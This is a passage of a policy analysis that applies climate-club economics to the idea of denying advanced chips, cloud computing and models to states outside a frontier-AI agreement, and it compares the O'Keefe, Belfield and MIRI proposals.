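# Denying chips, cloud access and models to states that stay outside an AI agreement

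## Free-riding, clubs and the inputs that frontier AI needs

A climate club is a group of states that agree to cut their greenhouse gas emissions and charge a tariff on goods from states that stay out. The tariff can make joining cheaper than staying out, even for a government that cares only about its own economy. In the economist William Nordhaus's model, set out in *Climate Clubs* (2015), a fairly low tariff can bring in a large membership. Some proposals for an international agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, rely on a similar threat. Members would deny outsiders advanced chips, cloud computing or models. Could denial hold an AI agreement together as a tariff might hold a climate agreement together?

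### Why states free-ride

Free-riding means enjoying a benefit without helping to pay for it. Suppose each ton of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage, spread evenly across ten countries of equal size, and cutting a ton costs $20. A country that cuts a ton alone pays $20 and avoids only $5 of damage to itself, although the cut saves the ten countries $50 in total. If all ten agree to cut one ton each, each pays $20, avoids $50 of damage and comes out $30 ahead. A country that leaves the agreement while the other nine keep cutting pays nothing and still avoids $45 of damage, so it is $15 better off than if it had stayed. Every other country has the same incentive to leave, however many have already left.

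The dollar figures are invented, but the logic comes from Nordhaus, who derives it for carbon prices. A country acting alone prices carbon only at its own share of the damage, so each of ten equal countries sets a tenth of the price that would be best for them jointly. Real countries differ in size, and a large one has more reason to cut its emissions because it suffers more of the harm they cause. Nordhaus accounts for this by adding up the squares of the countries' shares of world output, which gives an average carbon price of about 12 percent of the efficient one.

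A government can tax or fine free-riders within its own country, but nobody has that power over states, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it.

### What a club needs

States have nonetheless built lasting trade pacts and military alliances, and Nordhaus thinks that many of these work as clubs: voluntary groups whose members pay dues because membership is worth more than the dues. Drawing on a literature that goes back to the economist James Buchanan's work of 1965, he lists four conditions for a successful club:

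- There is a resource with the character of a public good that members can share, whether a golf course or the protection of an alliance.
- The arrangement leaves each member better off, even after it has paid its dues.
- Members can exclude or penalise outsiders at relatively low cost to themselves.
- The membership is stable, in that no one wants to leave.

A climate agreement cannot exclude non-members from the benefits of a cooler planet the way a golf club can keep non-members off its course. Nordhaus proposes denying them tariff-free access to the members' markets instead. The tariff is an external penalty, meaning that it applies to a different relationship from the one the agreement regulates. His example is a whale-protection treaty whose members put import duties on related products from a country that will not cooperate.

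An internal penalty uses only actions already available in the original problem. In the ten-country example, the nine loyal members could threaten to stop cutting emissions if the tenth leaves. Carrying out the threat would cost the leaver its $45, but it would also cost each of the nine the $25 they still gain from one another's cuts, so the leaver has good reason to doubt they would do it. An external penalty avoids this difficulty if it costs the members little to impose. Any tariff that costs the leaver more than $15 is enough to change its mind.

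Denying chips to a state outside an AI agreement can put pressure on it to join, physically limit what it can do if it doesn't, or do some of each. Like a tariff, denial changes what the outsider stands to gain or lose. But a state also needs chips for the activity that the agreement would regulate. A tariff on steel doesn't stop the outsider's power stations from running, whereas a state without chips has trouble training a frontier model.

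### What an AI agreement might ask of its members

The obligations are still only proposals. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes domestic rules that an international agency would harmonise and monitor, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Companies would tell their government before a very large training run, the months-long computation that produces a model. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually regulators might have to approve the run before it started. Data centres would report how their chips were being used, and inspectors might visit to check. A potentially dangerous model could need permission for release. The rules would apply only above a threshold of computing, for which Belfield cites 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as an emerging standard.

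*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies hold any frontier system built or used on their territory to common safety standards. Experts from a central body would carry out inspections, and members would also review one another. The states that gain most from AI would have a duty to share the benefits, partly to compensate for the burden of the rules.

A government might prefer that others carry that burden for several reasons. A company that waits for approval loses time to competitors that don't. Inspectors may also see trade secrets, and Belfield says this is why American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Keefe expects some states to feel tempted to loosen their laws to attract capital and talent, or to go easy on a national champion for security reasons. Belfield uses the term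 "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, for the extreme case of a country that attracts AI developers by asking little of them. If the members' restraint makes a worldwide catastrophe less likely, the haven's population is also safer, even though the haven has carried none of the burden.

Emissions are an imperfect parallel because a country that leaves a climate agreement adds only its own emissions to the total. If a single badly controlled AI system could do damage everywhere, one capable outsider might undo most of what the members had achieved. Each absence would then matter more, but the outsider would also have more to fear from its own lax controls than the $5 in the example. A government's temptation to free-ride will depend on how likely it thinks such a disaster is, and governments may well disagree about that.

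### From chip design to models

States that stay outside an AI agreement are hard to exclude from the safety it brings, just as states that don't cut emissions are hard to exclude from the benefits of a cooler climate. It is easier to deny outsiders the inputs to frontier AI, because several steps in the supply chain have very few suppliers.

The chain begins with chip design, where the main firm is the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, against 1.5 million from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power comes to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Nvidia took in $89 billion from data centres in a single quarter, according to Semafor's *Nvidia posts blowout quarter amid sustained chip demand* (2026). Its biggest rivals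 outside China are also American. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent, by value, of the world's 2025 supply of high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor.

Nvidia designs its chips but relies on foundries, firms that make chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 72.5 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4 percent for SMIC of China. These shares cover all chips, including simple ones in televisions, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of manufacturing on the most advanced processes at about 90 percent. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half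 as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack beside the processor, with thousands of tiny wires between them. Three firms dominate the market. In the second quarter of 2026 SK Hynix had 50 percent of revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, by the rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have moved ahead. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the investment firm Bernstein estimates third-quarter revenue from this memory at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Both are South Korean, so the leading supplier state is the same either way. Epoch AI's *Introducing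 the AI Chip Components explorer* describes all three firms as effectively sold out. Memory is also Huawei's main constraint at present. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its computing output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Making the chips requires lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Tom's Hardware notes that ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of EUV machines. According to *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom*, Nikon and Canon of Japan and SMEE of China compete with ASML only in lower-end machines, which use longer wavelengths. Export controls already restrict sales of the advanced machines to China, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own versions before 2030.

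Most finished chips go into data centres that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Much of this capacity is for rent. OpenAI and Anthropic, both leading model developers, own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies they rent from. A customer abroad can also rent chips that never enter its country.

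Epoch AI tracks five of the top AI model developers, all of them American companies or parts of one. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100s, a 2022 chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. Google DeepMind followed with 1.6 million, Anthropic with 1.2 million, Meta with 1 million and SpaceXAI with 0.6 million. It is hard to tell from these figures whether one developer could replace another. A state that cannot buy access to one company's model may turn to another's or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, but it has no similar alternatives to an ASML machine.

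Belfield compares the AI supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chain have only one to three. He concludes that a chip agreement would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to participate actively. However, an agreement that depends on these five suppliers would be vulnerable if one of them withdrew.

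### How an export licence works

Governments usually deny goods to other states through export licences, which firms must hold before they ship controlled items abroad. The government publishes a list of these items, defined by technical features such as a chip's computing power. An exporter checks its product against the list, then checks whether the destination, buyer or intended use triggers a licence requirement. In the United States, a firm that needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, and states what it wants to sell, to whom and for what purpose. The bureau consults other departments, including Defense and State, before it decides. It can attach conditions to an approval, such as a ban on resale or a right to check later that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. For some destinations, officials must presume refusal.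 A firm that ships without a required licence risks fines, and its staff risk prison. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims this authority over certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

The United States began using export licences to restrict sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022, chiefly to limit what China could buy or build. An export licence controls what an outsider buys, whereas a tariff taxes what it sells. Any member with a sizeable market can impose a tariff, but licensing matters only when a state's firms make something scarce. Trade continues at a higher price under a tariff, while refusing a licence can stop the sale altogether. Licensing also leaves officials free to set the terms. They may grant a licence once the buyer's government accepts inspections, or refuse it whatever that government agrees to.

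## How penalty tariffs hold a climate club together

Nordhaus uses a few lines of algebra to explain why voluntary climate agreements stay weak, then simulates the world economy to test how far a tariff can strengthen them.

### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

In Nordhaus's algebra, a country's welfare W is its output, minus what it spends on cutting emissions, minus the damage it suffers from climate change:

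W = θY − αμ²θY − γθE

Y is world output and θ is the country's share of it, so θY is the country's output. The country cuts a fraction μ of its emissions. The cost of these cuts is scaled by α and rises with the square of μ, because the cheapest cuts come first. Each ton of carbon dioxide does γ of damage worldwide, E is total world emissions, and the country bears a share θ of the damage.

A government that cares only about W cuts emissions until cutting one more ton would cost as much as the damage that ton does at home, so its carbon price is only its own share of the damage, θγ. The fraction it cuts is μ = θγσ/2α, where σ is emissions per dollar of output. Other countries' emissions make it worse off but don't appear in either formula, so in this model it has no reason to cut more when others do.

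Countries can do better by forming a coalition and pricing carbon at the combined damage to its members. But Nordhaus finds that when countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable. To see why, take ten equal countries again, with each ton of carbon doing $50 of damage worldwide and $5 in each country. Suppose each extra dollar on a country's carbon price cuts its emissions by a million tons. A country on its own sets a price of $5, members of a pair set $10, and members of a trio set $15. A country that leaves a coalition goes back to $5, and each remaining member lowers its price by $5 because the coalition no longer counts the damage to the country that left.

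| Members before one leaves | Leaver saves on cuts ($m) | Leaver suffers in extra damage ($m) | Net gain from leaving ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5 | 50 | −12.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 150 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 300 | 200 | 100 |

The saving grows roughly with the square of the coalition's size, while the extra damage grows only in proportion to it. The dollar figures here are invented, but Nordhaus finds the same limit whatever the number of countries or the damage per ton. In his ten-country example, the countries form five pairs and set a carbon price that is twice what they would set alone and a fifth of the efficient price. He suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China may have been a small coalition of this kind.

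### How the C-DICE model finds stable clubs

Real countries differ in size, carbon emissions and trading partners, so Nordhaus built C-DICE (the Coalition Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy). It divides the world into 15 regions. Some are single countries, such as China and India, and others are groups, such as the European Union. The model uses output, emissions and trade data from 2011 and assumes that each region bears climate damage in proportion to its output. A separate trade model by the economist Ralph Ossa estimates how tariffs affect each region's income.

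A club in C-DICE has two settings: the minimum carbon price that members must charge at home and the penalty tariff that they put on all goods from outsiders. Nordhaus tries 44 combinations, pairing four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) with eleven tariffs from zero to 10 percent. The minimum price always equals the assumed worldwide damage from emitting a ton.

He taxes all goods, not just the carbon in them, because most emissions come from producing goods and services that aren't traded internationally. The United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a duty on the carbon in its exports would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

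Fifteen regions can each join or stay out, which makes 32,768 possible clubs. Nordhaus calls a club stable only if no region, and no group of regions acting together, would gain by joining or leaving. Checking every club against every other would take about a billion comparisons, so his program searches at random. It starts with some club, picks a group of regions and reverses the status of each. If every region in the group is better off, the new club replaces the old one. The program repeats this until no switch succeeds or until it keeps returning to the same clubs.

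The search usually settles within 100 rounds, although Nordhaus ran it for up to 50,000. It found a stable club for 38 of the 44 combinations, and in the other six it cycled among clubs of similar size. When he started it from the countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and set no tariff on outsiders, the club broke up in every run.

### The US decision at $25 a ton

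In Nordhaus's worked example, the target carbon price is $25 per ton of CO2, the other high-income countries have already joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | Cost of cutting emissions | Climate damage avoided | Effect of tariffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff, US joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| No tariff, US stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
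| 4% tariff, US joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| 4% tariff, US stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff, the United States would spend another $11.6 billion on emissions cuts if it joined, and would avoid another $3.4 billion of damage at home. It is therefore $8.2 billion better off outside the club, where it still gains $7.3 billion, almost all of it from other countries' efforts.

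Under the 4 percent tariff, the United States loses $15.6 billion if it stays outside the club, because its exports face the duty. If it joins, it avoids that loss and gains $36.7 billion by charging the duty on goods from the remaining outsiders. These benefits total $52.3 billion, so after subtracting the $8.2 billion cost of joining, the United States is $44.1 billion better off as a member.

About 70 percent of the incentive to join is thus the profit from taxing others. Escaping the penalty would be enough by itself to make joining worthwhile, but by only $7.4 billion (−$1.2 billion instead of −$8.6 billion). The profit also shrinks as the club grows, because fewer outsiders are left to tax. Once everyone has joined, only the penalty keeps a member in. Nordhaus estimates that penalty at $10 billion a year for the United States with a 2 percent tariff, less than the $16 billion of damage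 that its extra emissions would do to other countries if it stayed out.

### Why members would carry out the threat

A threat is more believable if the country making it would gain by carrying it out, and a country that buys enough to influence prices can gain from a small tariff. Suppose a large country imports 100 million shirts at $10 each and imposes a 10 percent tariff. Demand falls, and foreign makers lower their price to $9.50 to keep most of the business. With the tariff, shoppers pay $10.45 and buy 95 million shirts. They are about $44 million worse off, but the treasury collects about $90 million, so the country gains about $46 million overall. The foreign makers lose about $49 million.

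Economists call this an improvement in the terms of trade, meaning that the country gets more imports for each unit of its exports. Hagen and Schneider (2017) explain in *Boon or Bane?* that this gain grows in proportion to the tariff, while the loss from lost trade grows with the tariff's square. A low tariff therefore benefits the country that levies it, but a high enough one hurts it. The optimal tariff is the rate at which the benefit peaks. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) estimate in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* that the best border tax for a country, counting import and export taxes together, has a median of about 17 percent across goods, well above Nordhaus's 4 percent.

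Most sanctions lack this advantage. Nordhaus gives the example of European measures against Russian energy companies, which would probably raise energy prices in Europe too. A state that bans its own exports loses sales and collects no duty.

Pomerleau (2020), in *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club*, objects that consumers in the member countries would pay for the tariff. Consumers in the example do pay, and the country gains only because the tariff revenue exceeds their loss. C-DICE counts total national income but not who receives it, so a government that fears a consumer backlash more than it values the revenue might hesitate to impose a tariff that it would impose in the model.

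### Demanding targets drive members away

With no tariff, no region joins at any of the four carbon prices. At $25 a ton, a 1 percent tariff leaves six of the 15 regions outside, and a tariff of 2 or 3 percent brings in all 15. At $50, it takes a tariff of about 5 percent to capture more than 90 percent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff doesn't bring in every region.

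The higher target makes joining much more expensive but doesn't change the penalty for staying out. A large country with a tenth of the world's damage has to raise its carbon price from $2.50 to $25 under the lower target, but from $10 to $100 under the higher one. In Nordhaus's algebra, the net cost of joining grows with the square of the target, so quadrupling the target multiplies the cost by sixteen. In the US example, that cost would rise from $8.2 billion to about $131 billion, while the penalty from the 4 percent tariff would still be $52.3 billion.

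Each departure then encourages more, because the club's market shrinks, its tariff covers less of an outsider's trade, and staying out costs even less. At a $100 target and a 9 percent tariff, the search kept cycling among clubs that averaged 3.9 members. With medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 one.

Regions also differ in how readily they join. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 percent and the European Union in 83 percent, against 63 percent for China, 53 percent for India and 45 percent for South Africa. Joining costs more for regions that burn a lot of carbon per dollar of output. Nordhaus also calculated the target carbon price that would suit each region best if each ton emitted did $25 of damage and the tariff were 5 percent. These prices range from $9 for South Africa and $14 for China to $28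 for the United States and $38 for the European Union. Founders who choose terms that suit themselves may therefore deter the countries whose emissions they most need to cut. An AI agreement could have the same problem if its rules burden the leading developers most.

Later work finds that climate clubs can support higher carbon prices, but only up to a limit. In *Dynamic climate clubs*, Nordhaus (2021) models a club over many periods and finds that penalty tariffs and rapid progress in low-carbon technology can together achieve governments' climate goals, though neither is enough alone. Cheaper clean technology lowers the cost of joining, so the same penalty can support a stricter target. In *Steps Toward International Climate Governance*, a panel discussion with Goldberg and Barrett published in 2021, Nordhaus put the highest price a club could support at between $100 and $200 a ton, depending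 on the tariff. Bourany (2024) finds that the club that would do most for global welfare has a $100 carbon tax, a 50 percent tariff on goods from outsiders, and every country except Russia as a member. That tariff is five times the highest rate in C-DICE.

C-DICE also assumes that every ton of emissions does the same damage. Nordhaus briefly considers an alternative in which damage is unlimited once emissions pass a threshold. Countries could divide the emissions cuts in many ways and still stay below it. He thinks such a club might survive one country's departure but not several countries joining and leaving, and he leaves its design to others. An AI agreement that a single outsider could undo would resemble this case more than the one he modelled.

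### When outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumes throughout C-DICE that outsiders accept the tariff without imposing one of their own. He proposes amending international trade law to permit penalty tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. That would be hard, because World Trade Organization rules generally require a member to treat all the others alike, and Pomerleau points out that changing this principle needs a unanimous vote. The countries the club meant to penalise could therefore block the change.

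Hagen and Schneider rerun the exercise with the same 15 regions and a more detailed trade model, and let outsiders retaliate with a tariff at the same rate. Retaliation matters most when a club is starting. In C-DICE, with a 2 percent tariff, the United States would gain $23 billion a year as a club's only member by taxing its imports. When the other regions retaliate, a lone founder loses instead, roughly $10 billion for the United States and $30 billion for China. Having no club then becomes a stable outcome, because no region wants to go first.

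Their algebra shows how large a club must be before tariffs encourage members to stay. A tariff costs its target slightly more than it earns the country that levies it, as with the $49 million and $46 million in the shirt example. When two countries tax each other, both therefore lose a little, so each wants as few opponents as possible. In a world of N equal countries, a member of a club of k faces N − k opponents. If it leaves, it faces the k − 1 remaining members. The tariffs therefore encourage it to leave if the club has fewer than (N + 1)/2 members and to stay if the club has more. With 15 equal regions, the turning point is eight.

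In the full simulation, with regions of realistic size, the turning point is well above half of world output. Even without tariffs, some regions in this model cooperate voluntarily. They produce 58 percent of world output when damage is $12.50 per ton and 32 percent when it is $50. In most of the cases Hagen and Schneider tried, such a coalition would break up if it added a tariff and outsiders could retaliate.

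Barrett described a similar pattern in the 2021 discussion with Nordhaus. He said international cooperation tends to succeed when it has a tipping point, a number of participants beyond which others want to join too. He suggested that linking trade to climate might create one. According to Hagen and Schneider's figures, however, a penalty tariff helps only a club that has already passed the tipping point, so the founders need some other reason to reach it.

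Retaliation doesn't always defeat the threat of tariffs. Böhringer, Carbone and Rutherford (2016), whose work Hagen and Schneider summarise, let outsiders choose between joining, retaliating and doing nothing, and still found that carbon tariffs could widen cooperation. They didn't test whether existing members would rather leave. Böhringer and Rutherford (2017) asked whether tariffs could force the United States back into the Paris Agreement, and concluded that even a trade war would not be a credible threat against a country with so much market power.

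Farrokhi and Lashkaripour are more hopeful about clubs, although outsiders retaliate in their model too. They divide the world into 19 countries and regions and the economy into 18 industries. A few founders commit first. Members then charge outsiders whatever border taxes benefit the members most, and outsiders set their taxes on members in the same way. For each set of founders, they look for the highest carbon price at which every country still joins. They compare the resulting cut in emissions with the 41 percent cut that a globally optimal carbon price would achieve.

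| Founders | Highest price at which all join ($ per ton) | Cut in world emissions | Share of the optimal cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and US | 53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, US and China | 89 | 28.0% | 68% |

More powerful founders can ask more of members. When the European Union and the United States start the club, close trading partners such as Canada and Turkey join first. This adds to the pressure on countries further away. China joins late, and India and Australia join last. No country pays the penalty.

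A club led by the European Union alone can succeed in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, whereas Hagen and Schneider's clubs need more than half the world economy. Much of the difference probably comes from how each model treats the founders. Hagen and Schneider allow any member to leave at any point, but Farrokhi and Lashkaripour keep the founders in while the club is small and check only at the end that they have gained overall. Geography also helps, because a country that sells mostly to the founders may prefer a tariff war with everyone else to one with them, even if the founders are a minority. The more optimistic result therefore depends on a few large economies accepting early losses, which a government facing an election might not be willing to do.

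### Border taxes and clubs in practice

Governments have so far preferred a milder tool, a tax on the carbon in imported goods. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour calculate that this would do very little to reduce free-riding. If each country priced carbon purely in its own interest, world emissions would fall by 5.4 percent. Adding the best possible border taxes would cut the remaining emissions by 1.3 percent, whereas moving to the globally optimal carbon price would cut them by 37.6 percent. The border taxes would achieve 3.4 percent of the reduction that cooperation could.

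They argue that a tax based on the average emissions of a country's whole industry gives no single factory a reason to clean up. More than 80 percent of the emissions from production also come from industries that trade relatively little. And when the tax reduces demand for fossil fuel, the fuel gets cheaper, so countries without a carbon price burn more of it. A club's penalty avoids these problems because it puts pressure on governments, which can tax all the carbon their economies burn.

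The main working example is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which since January 2026 has put a charge on imports such as steel, cement and aluminium. It improves on the tax in the model by using a producer's own emissions where possible. It also deducts any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so a foreign government can keep some of the money at home by introducing its own carbon price. According to *How to navigate the EU’s CBAM trilemma* (2026), EU institutions have repeatedly presented the charge as a way to prompt other countries to adopt climate policies as strict as Europe's. But the charge depends on the emissions from making the goods a country sells to Europe, so a country that sells Europe little steel or cement can ignore it at little cost, whatever its total emissions.

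No group of states has combined a common carbon price with a general tariff on outsiders. The G7 countries founded the Climate Club in 2022, and dozens of states have joined it, but it neither sets a carbon price nor penalises states for staying out. According to Nordhaus, the voluntary approach had achieved little by 2019, when countries with no carbon price produced about 80 percent of emissions and the worldwide average price was just under $2 a ton.

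Trade penalties have a better record in protecting the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and Hagen and Schneider note that the threat of these restrictions is reputed to have helped secure full participation. Because the penalty applies to the same substances the treaty controls, it is a closer parallel to withholding chips than a tariff on all goods would be.

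## The case for making AI inputs conditional on joining

The United States designed its 2022 chip controls to hold China back, not to get it to join an agreement. Belfield wrote in 2024 that they cut China off from the most advanced chips and gave it no way to regain access. He proposes building on them to create conditional denial, which would end when the outside state accepted stated obligations. He expects the controls to last because both main American parties support them. If he is right, supplier states will lose those sales anyway and might as well offer to restore access in exchange for commitments.

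### Four bargains

O'Keefe's Chips for Peace and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let frontier development continue under common safety rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt that development. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of such an agreement. A fourth plan has the same goal but is meant for middle powers, which would start without waiting for the United States or China.

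| | O'Keefe | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | Middle-power plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Most states that accept the terms, around a core of the US and its democratic allies | States that meet an international agency's safeguards, probably starting with US allies | All states, led by the US and China | All states; it takes effect once signatories have 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population |
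| What members must do | Regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep high-risk systems from outsiders | Follow the safeguards and track advanced chips | Ban large training runs and some AI research, and open data centres to inspectors | Accept limits and inspections like those in the MIRI draft |
| What outsiders lose | Chips, and perhaps large-scale cloud computing and high-risk models | Large quantities of the most advanced chips | AI chips and the equipment to make them | AI hardware and software, and the chance to sell AI services to members |
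| What ends the denial | Joining and complying | A finding that the state complies | Joining | Joining |
| What happens to a member that breaks the rules | Expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier hardware and software | No more chip imports until it complies again | Closer monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions or, in the last resort, force | The first version sets no special penalty for defecting |

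The plans differ greatly in how much they would withhold. Belfield would restrict only state-of-the-art AI chips and the most advanced equipment for making them. He and his co-authors estimate that these are about 1 in 400,000 chips, so an outsider could still buy phones, cars and ordinary servers. Scher and colleagues would have members refuse by default to sell outsiders any AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. The 28-nanometre process dates from about 2011, and the rule would cover the main processor of nearly every current phone and laptop. If officials were strict about granting authorisation, the penalty would reach most of an outsider's electronics industry and be more like a tariff on all goods.

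Joining is also worth more under some plans than others. A member of O'Keefe's or Belfield's scheme may train frontier models if it follows the safety rules. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold that Belfield cites for extra scrutiny. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Members could still run existing models and develop specialised ones, such as those for medicine or self-driving cars.

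That offer might appeal to a government that wants AI for its hospitals and businesses, but it doesn't appeal to one that wants superintelligence. A strict AI agreement may drive members away, as a high carbon price may in a climate club. Unlike a climate club, it also forbids one of the main things a state might want the chips for.

O'Keefe expects his scheme to look at first like a new CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states coordinated export controls. Belfield would also start from export controls. Under his plan, members would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. Audits would follow, then security features in the chips themselves. Members would not withhold chips from states that reject the safeguards until the last phase. The supplier states would therefore have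 to maintain their lead and their controls for years before they could use them to recruit other states.

### Punishing and disabling at once

Denying AI chips to a state outside the agreement can protect the members even if that state never joins. Without chips, the state loses income because it can't run the best existing models at a competitive cost, and MIRI points out that it also can't train a new frontier model in a reasonable time. A penalty tariff in a climate agreement, by contrast, does nothing for the climate if the outsider decides to pay it.

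Such protection is worth more if a single holdout could cause the catastrophe. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. They expect a third country would catch up, likely in a couple of years, if the United States and China both stopped but ignored everyone else. An agreement with their goal therefore can't depend on persuading every government.

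How much denial limits an outsider depends partly on what it already owns. Belfield argues that AI chips are hard to stockpile, because each generation falls behind within years or even months, and a company that stops buying new ones will soon be unable to compete. MIRI adds that chips break down with use. But old chips can still train a model slowly, and better algorithms reduce the computing required. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

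If suppliers cut off a state that has 1,000 H100s running at half their rated speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take it 6.4 years. If it waited two years for better algorithms, it could then match that model in about eight and a half months. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that algorithmic efficiency might improve 60-fold a year for those catching up. At that rate the state could wait one year and then finish in 39 days.

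The members would have better models by then if they had kept developing AI. That would help if the main danger is an outsider getting ahead of them, but much less if AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, because the outsider would still reach that level later. And if the members had stopped, as the MIRI draft requires, the outsider would be catching up with models that were no longer improving.

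Scher and colleagues therefore combine denial with a ban on research into better training methods. MIRI explains that the ban would also apply abroad, so members' citizens and companies couldn't fund, teach or equip such research in an outsider's laboratories. If members have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, the draft also authorises them, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved. Under this plan, denial only has to slow outsiders down long enough for members to notice what they are doing.

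### Getting the chips back

Admitting a state to an AI agreement carries a risk that a climate club doesn't face, because the inputs that reward members can also be used to break the agreement. Tariff-free trade does little to help a country abandon its carbon price, but a state that joins an AI agreement can buy chips, leave, and use them for the training runs the agreement restricts. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

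O'Keefe discusses the benefits that leading AI states would share with other members, especially poorer ones. He warns that a badly designed programme could let a state defect and keep the chips or model weights (the trained parameters) it had received. He wants benefits that strengthen the recipients while being "robust to their defection". He lists five options: subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing for running them, domestic capacity-building and cash.

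Some of these benefits would be easier to withdraw than others if a recipient defected. A company that hosts a model in its own data centre can cut off a customer the same day. Money already paid can't be recovered, but the recipient can't use it to train a model unless someone will sell it chips. Hardware and weights on the recipient's territory stay there. The benefits that are easiest to withdraw are the ones that leave recipients most dependent on the provider, yet O'Keefe also wants recipients to take the lead in deciding what they receive. He doesn't claim to have reconciled the two aims, and says that whether the scheme is viable may depend on tools that nobody has yet designed.

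Belfield describes some controls that could be built into chips. A chip could require a regularly renewed electronic certificate and slow down or stop working without it. Manufacturers could also limit how fast chips exchange data, which would make it hard to join them into a cluster large enough for frontier training. Members might then sell limited chips to states they wouldn't trust with normal ones. With such features, a supplier could withdraw hardware almost as easily as a subscription, unless the government holding the chips could defeat the lock. O'Keefe says nobody yet knows how well these mechanisms would stand up to a well-resourced adversary.

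Scher and colleagues put more weight on limiting what a departing state could build. A chip is useful for a few years, but a factory can make chips for many, so they would approve chip sales between members by default but not sales of chipmaking equipment. The agreement's Executive Council would have to approve equipment sales unanimously, after considering whether the buyer might leave. The Council could also cap the world's yearly chip production so that nobody built up a reserve. A state that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

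A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate with its own disarmament, although its refusal would at least warn the others. The founders, the United States and China, would be hardest to restrain, because the council would start with only those two members and decide by consensus. Presumably neither would vote to punish itself. The draft suggests that the two could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips.

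They also assume that members can safely keep running the models they already have. In August 2025 they judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement is already less convincing, because AI systems do a growing share of the leading developers' research. If running a model can advance AI nearly as much as training one, an agreement concedes more by letting members keep their chips.

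### Who would join, and who would supply

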